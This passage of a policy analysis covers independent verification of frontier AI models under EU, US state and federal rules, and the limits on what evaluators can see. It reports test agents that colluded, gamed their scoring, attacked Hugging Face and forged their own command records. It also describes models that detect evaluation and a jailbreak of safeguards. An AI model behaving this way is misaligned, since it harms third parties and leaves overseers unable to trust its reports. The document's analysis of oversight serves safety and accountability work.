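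Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developers' own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and good information security. The developer chooses them, and no public body licenses them.

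A developer can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when it can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early and found no suitable evaluator, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

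The second exception avoids the kind of queue that Europe's medical device rules created. It also gives developers less reason to help new evaluators get started, since developers can proceed without an evaluator when there is a shortage.

After release, developers must give some external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, along with any available reports from external evaluators, or explain why there were none. The European regulator should therefore see more than its counterpart in Illinois, although the evaluators' confidentiality agreements may limit what it receives.

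Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The developer does not choose these experts, so this is the closest any of the laws in force comes to assigning a verifier. But the Commission can use this power only when the information it has obtained is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

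Notified bodies have a much smaller role under the AI Act than for medical devices, and none for general-purpose models. For most high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the developer checks its own compliance. Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can choose to do the same if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, they need a notified body. AI in products that already need a notified body, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's existing procedure.

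The delay in standards therefore affects verification too. If the rules for biometric systems take effect before suitable standards exist, every developer of such a system will need a notified body, and there may not be enough notified bodies.

### What a private verifier may decide in America

A European notified body can keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate. American courts are more wary of giving a private body that kind of power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry set working hours and wages for the rest. The Court objected that the law let companies control competitors whose interests conflicted with their own.

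Congress then passed a new law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in 1940. Courts have since generally followed the same principle, that a private body may advise or assist the government but a public official must keep control of the decision.

In 2025 the Supreme Court applied this principle to a private company that helps run a telephone subsidy fund. It allowed the arrangement because the company only makes recommendations to the FCC. Lower courts have been stricter when a private body can punish people. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that a private regulator of stockbrokers probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. Appeals courts have also disagreed over a private authority that polices horse racing, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider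 those cases.

The limits on Congress do not apply directly to state legislatures, but state constitutions often contain similar ones. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court ruled against a foundation, run by cotton growers, that could charge other growers for pest control. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits states' ability to give power to people with a financial interest in the outcome.

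The laws in Illinois and California probably raise no such problem, because their auditors only report what they find. The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose would be more open to legal challenge, since they could write requirements and impose fines. The scheme would be safer in court if a public agency approved the requirements and could overturn a fine before the developer had to pay.

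If the Commerce Department reviewed an IVO's unfavourable assessment under the FRONTIER Act and then decided what to do, the arrangement would resemble private review at the FDA. A court would be more likely to object if a failed assessment automatically stopped a developer from releasing a model. The FCC's private certifiers can approve phones partly because the agency writes the limits and can set an approval aside.

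Courts mostly ask whether the agency has the power to overrule the private body, not whether the agency's staff know enough to use that power well. A scheme could therefore be constitutional even if officials approved everything the verifiers sent them.

### Who supports each scheme

| | Illinois | California's 2026 laws | California's proposals | Connecticut's pilot | FRONTIER Act | EU code of practice |
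|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No, but signatories must seek external evaluation |
| Who licenses the verifier? | Nobody | A state agency designates IVOs and registers auditors | The state | Department of Consumer Protection | Commerce Department, for IVOs | Nobody |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The developer | Perhaps the state chooses; the developer pays | The company | Apparently the developer | The developer |
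| What standard applies? | The Act and the developer's own framework | State law for audits; the IVO's own methods for risk | State baseline standards | Harm prevention or state law | The developer's framework, and whether it is adequate | The code and the developer's own framework |
| Who sees the full findings? | The auditor and the developer | The client | State regulators | Unclear | Unclear | The developer and usually the AI Office |
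| What is the effect on liability? | No protection | Relevant evidence | None announced | Evidence in lawsuits | Unclear | None in private lawsuits, but it can affect EU fines |
| When does it start? | 2028 | IVO criteria and register in 2027 | Needs legislation | Passed in 2026 | Not yet law | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The voluntary measures won large majorities. Virginia's study passed by votes of 84–14 and 40–0, according to Fathom (2026), and California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31–7. These votes are weak evidence of support for mandatory checks, because none of the measures required developers to do anything. The Illinois audit requirement does bind developers, and it remained contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

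Fathom sponsored SB 813 and welcomed the measures in Connecticut, Virginia and Congress. It thinks competing verifiers can update their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a statute. AI safety groups also supported SB 813, while technology trade associations opposed it even though its audits were voluntary. They may have feared that customers, courts or later laws would turn a voluntary audit into an expected one. The November proposals suggest that this concern was reasonable.

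Some developers want stricter rules than most legislatures have passed. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, and compares this oversight to the FAA's. The FAA is a mixed precedent because it let Boeing's own staff certify most of the 737 MAX.

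Anthropic's proposal would also let the evaluator publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's risk assessment, which would make it more open than the Illinois system. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the proposal, because requiring all large developers to pay for outside testing would raise costs for rivals that now do less of it. But Anthropic would also have to accept public reviews of its own work that it did not control.

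The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say it would regulate only a handful of companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says it spares start-ups from federal red tape, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Large developers might also prefer a single federal system to several state ones. Newsom has called for strong national rules, but he might object to a federal law that stopped California from going further. President Trump is another obstacle, because he wants faster AI development and has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

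### Technical questions the laws leave open

A verifier can learn much more from testing a model than from reading about it. Illinois guarantees its auditors access to documents but does not mention access to models. California's report calls for sufficient access, which a future law would have to define. The EU code is more specific, but after a release it lets the developer decide how many outside evaluators are enough.

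The texts also leave it largely unclear how long a finding stays valid. Illinois lets each developer decide when it has changed a model enough to require a new public report, and its audits are annual. If the pace AISI describes continued, its measure of what models can do on software tasks would grow about sevenfold between audits. The FRONTIER Act's continuing assessments would help. In Connecticut, a company might use its verification in a lawsuit over a model it had since modified, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give the earlier result.

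The hardest question is how much risk is acceptable. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to decide what counts as "adequate" mitigation, and developers that sign the EU code set their own criteria for acceptable risk. In California, each IVO proposes its own measurements, and under AB 1405 auditors must follow widely recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. Suppose one IVO approves a model that gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts, while a stricter IVO approves a model that does so in one of every 100,000. Both models would have an IVO's approval, but in a million attempts the first would give dangerous help about 1,000 times and the second about ten times.

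Before recommending a scheme, Virginia's commission must consider whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" of risk are available. If it finds few such metrics for catastrophic risks, the state could still have verifiers check whether developers keep their own promises, as auditors in Illinois will.

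## What AI verifiers can see and do today

An auditor needs a developer's documents to check whether the developer kept its promises. Judging whether a model is dangerous takes people who can test it, and apart from developers and governments, only a few small organisations have much experience doing this.

### Who would do the work

The best-known AI verifier is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded in 2022 after leaving OpenAI. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It had 20 employees in March 2024 (TIME, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026 (CNBC, 2026). Donors gave it $13.6 million in 2024 and committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

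METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. Its donors include foundations, individuals and Britain's AISI, and a contract with the EU's AI Office provides a small part of its income. However, developers give it valuable free access to their models.

Other evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers or covertly work against them, Transluce examines the quality of developers' own tests, and SecureBio covers biological risks. Vals AI, a commercial firm that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Accounting and consulting firms have far more staff, and one, Accenture, now evaluates Anthropic's safeguards through its AI business, Faculty.

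### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

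OpenAI originally offered the investigators two days on its premises. It provided about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in this material, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

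To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their set included the agents that wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This check, similar to an auditor matching deliveries to invoices, is a good defence against a developer that hands over only convenient records. But the investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

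The agents were supposed to work alone, break into pieces of software, and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 of them eventually did. Within hours they worked out how to generate the codes. They wrongly believed the scoring program would also read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

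Agents had falsified the record of at least one command in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot, but a fully successful forgery might have left no trace.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI's comments. METR stands by its conclusions and says it disclosed in the report any other important information that OpenAI removed.

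METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It used most of that to have an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR said its concern was that its AI analysts were unreliable and probably made errors that nobody caught.

### Judging a developer's argument

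Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, and an earlier METR review comes closer to this. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed that argument, took about seven weeks, and relied on documents and correspondence.

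Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. Five initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one never directly answered the question.

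METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed that the risk was very low only because of outside evidence, including its own tests. An auditor under the Illinois law could have confirmed that the survey took place without addressing whether Anthropic's evidence was adequate. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the review.

### Four levels of assurance

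Readers of an audit need to know how much it could have missed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much the auditor sees and how far it has to trust the developer.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Time and rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Use of several versions of a model, some internal documents and a few interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Hidden abilities, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
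| 2. Moderate | Partial view of the model's workings, training and test logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas it did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
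| 4. Very high | Hardware checks, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, an auditor might report that it tested a model for three weeks and found no sign that the model could reliably help with new cyberattacks. At the second, it would repeat some of the developer's tests to see whether it got the same results. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They regard METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risks as one of the first audits at level 1. Some of them work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that could gain from more auditing, but they openly acknowledge how little the lower levels prove.

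The top two levels, 3 and 4, are not yet feasible because they require auditors to detect a developer that is trying to deceive them. At level 3, the auditor must account for the developer's computing well enough to rule out a large secret training run. That requires cryptographic records of what the computers did and software that detects when a model's behaviour drifts. Level 4 adds chips that can prove what they have run, and auditors would destroy samples to check for tampering.

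These methods need more research and trials, as well as institutions to support them. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, and an oversight body must be able to inspect it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. The Hugging Face attack has since made this more difficult, because level 3 requires monitoring that works as intended, and OpenAI's agents had been trying to falsify their own records.

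### Access in late 2026

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has. The few that saw models before release rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Developers seldom showed them a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

Many evaluators had less time to test models in 2026. In July, some told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with limited usage.

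A few evaluators now see much more. In June OpenAI gave METR the full chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of the model without its usual guardrails. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company with roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six cannot see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can remove passages only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

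METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators in a middle tier see less but can publish freely, while those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. A team of six at Apollo has four months to study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's tests of how models behave. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a smaller task than the broad survey it had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

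OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Auditors in Illinois will have to make that kind of check from 2028.

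### Why a model is harder to test than a boiler

A boiler that withstands one and a half times its working pressure has a known margin of safety, but AI evaluators have no agreed scale, and the choice of scoring rule can greatly change the result.

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these numbers reliable, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

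Even a well-designed test shows only what a model did on that occasion. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get instructions for a weapon and fail every time. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or about 3,000 successes in a million attempts. This calculation assumes that users try the same kinds of request as the testers, but a determined attacker would look for a different kind. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results mean much outside the specific setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said accuracy gets worse when evaluators move from a single model to several agents working together.

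Tests also become less useful as models improve. Leading models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the results hardly distinguish them. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 20 flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running it.

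Because developers keep changing their models, evaluators may never get to test the version that customers use. AISI took only six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past the safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that other outside testers confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Brundage and colleagues say that developers sometimes substitute a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluator.

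Developers also run many models at once, so an audit of the best-known model can miss a riskier one. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face transcripts ran on an internal model that OpenAI had not released.

Some models can tell when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its own evaluation, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that this makes it hard to predict how such a model would behave outside a test. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so visible, because OpenAI was evidently able to catch it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. Boiler inspectors did not have this problem, because a boiler cannot detect an inspection and change its behaviour.

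Testing can also be dangerous, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that evaluators should start during training, because a model with bad goals could do harm before its developer releases it. An annual audit or a check just before release would come too late to prevent that harm.

### Pledges and dismissals

The new access depends on promises that the companies made within a few weeks. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. At the White House on 29 September, President Trump presented a one-page accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed. It includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor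 or evaluator". The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face and consider the November agreements a retreat from Altman's promise.

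The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company may have good reasons to punish employees who mishandle secrets, and dismissed employees have a motive to give an explanation that makes them look better. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, and evaluators rely on them to know where to look.

### The price of staying welcome

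Evaluators also have reasons to be careful about what they say. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told California senators about "soft pressure," according to CalMatters. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

METR's report on Hugging Face supports this. It acknowledges that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that the investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls about drafting and redactions. METR received no fee, but the developer still had influence, because a developer that controls access can withhold it even from an evaluator funded by donors.

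Accenture has a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic has said payment for verification should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as it did for the plants in the treatment group in Gujarat.

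More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in September asking for common standards. They want evaluators to control their own publications, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and get the same access as a developer's own safety staff. They also want each developer to admit several evaluation groups, which would make it harder to punish one for a critical report. Tom's Guide describes what appears to be the same letter as saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, a condition that would exclude Accenture.

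### Whether there are enough verifiers

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the talent to verify AI already exists in organisations such as METR, Apollo and SecureBio and in cybersecurity and audit firms. They say there is no system that requires and rewards the use of that talent. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom and Gillian Hadfield helped devise regulatory markets, so both have a stake in the debate. Kevin Werbach, who leads an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now".

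Freedman and Hadfield are probably right about the Illinois audits. Only a few developers qualify, the first audits are more than a year away, and large audit firms know how to compare a company's records with its written policies, though they would need to hire some AI specialists.

Continuing assessments, which the FRONTIER Act and California's November proposals call for, would be much harder to staff. If six developers each needed a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 experienced evaluators in total. METR employs fewer than 50 people, including its operations and policy teams. If each developer admitted two or three groups, as the open letter recommends, they would need 72 to 108 evaluators. Vals AI's growth shows that an evaluation company can hire quickly, but people who can judge whether a model is hiding something are scarcer than people who can run a standard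 test, and developers want to hire them too.

Fees look like a smaller obstacle. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of six developers would cost $6 million, a fraction of what METR's donors have recently pledged. Computing may cost more than staff. METR used about $67,000 worth of computing a day at OpenAI. At that rate, 250 working days would cost almost $17 million, more than all the contributions METR received in 2024. Few assessments would need that much, but an evaluator that needs even a tenth of it will find it hard to refuse free computing from the developer.

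The laws also assume that developers will pay their verifiers, but METR, the most experienced private evaluator, does not accept payment from developers. It could do the required work only at its donors' expense, unless it changes that policy or a legislature collects the fees and distributes them through a public fund.
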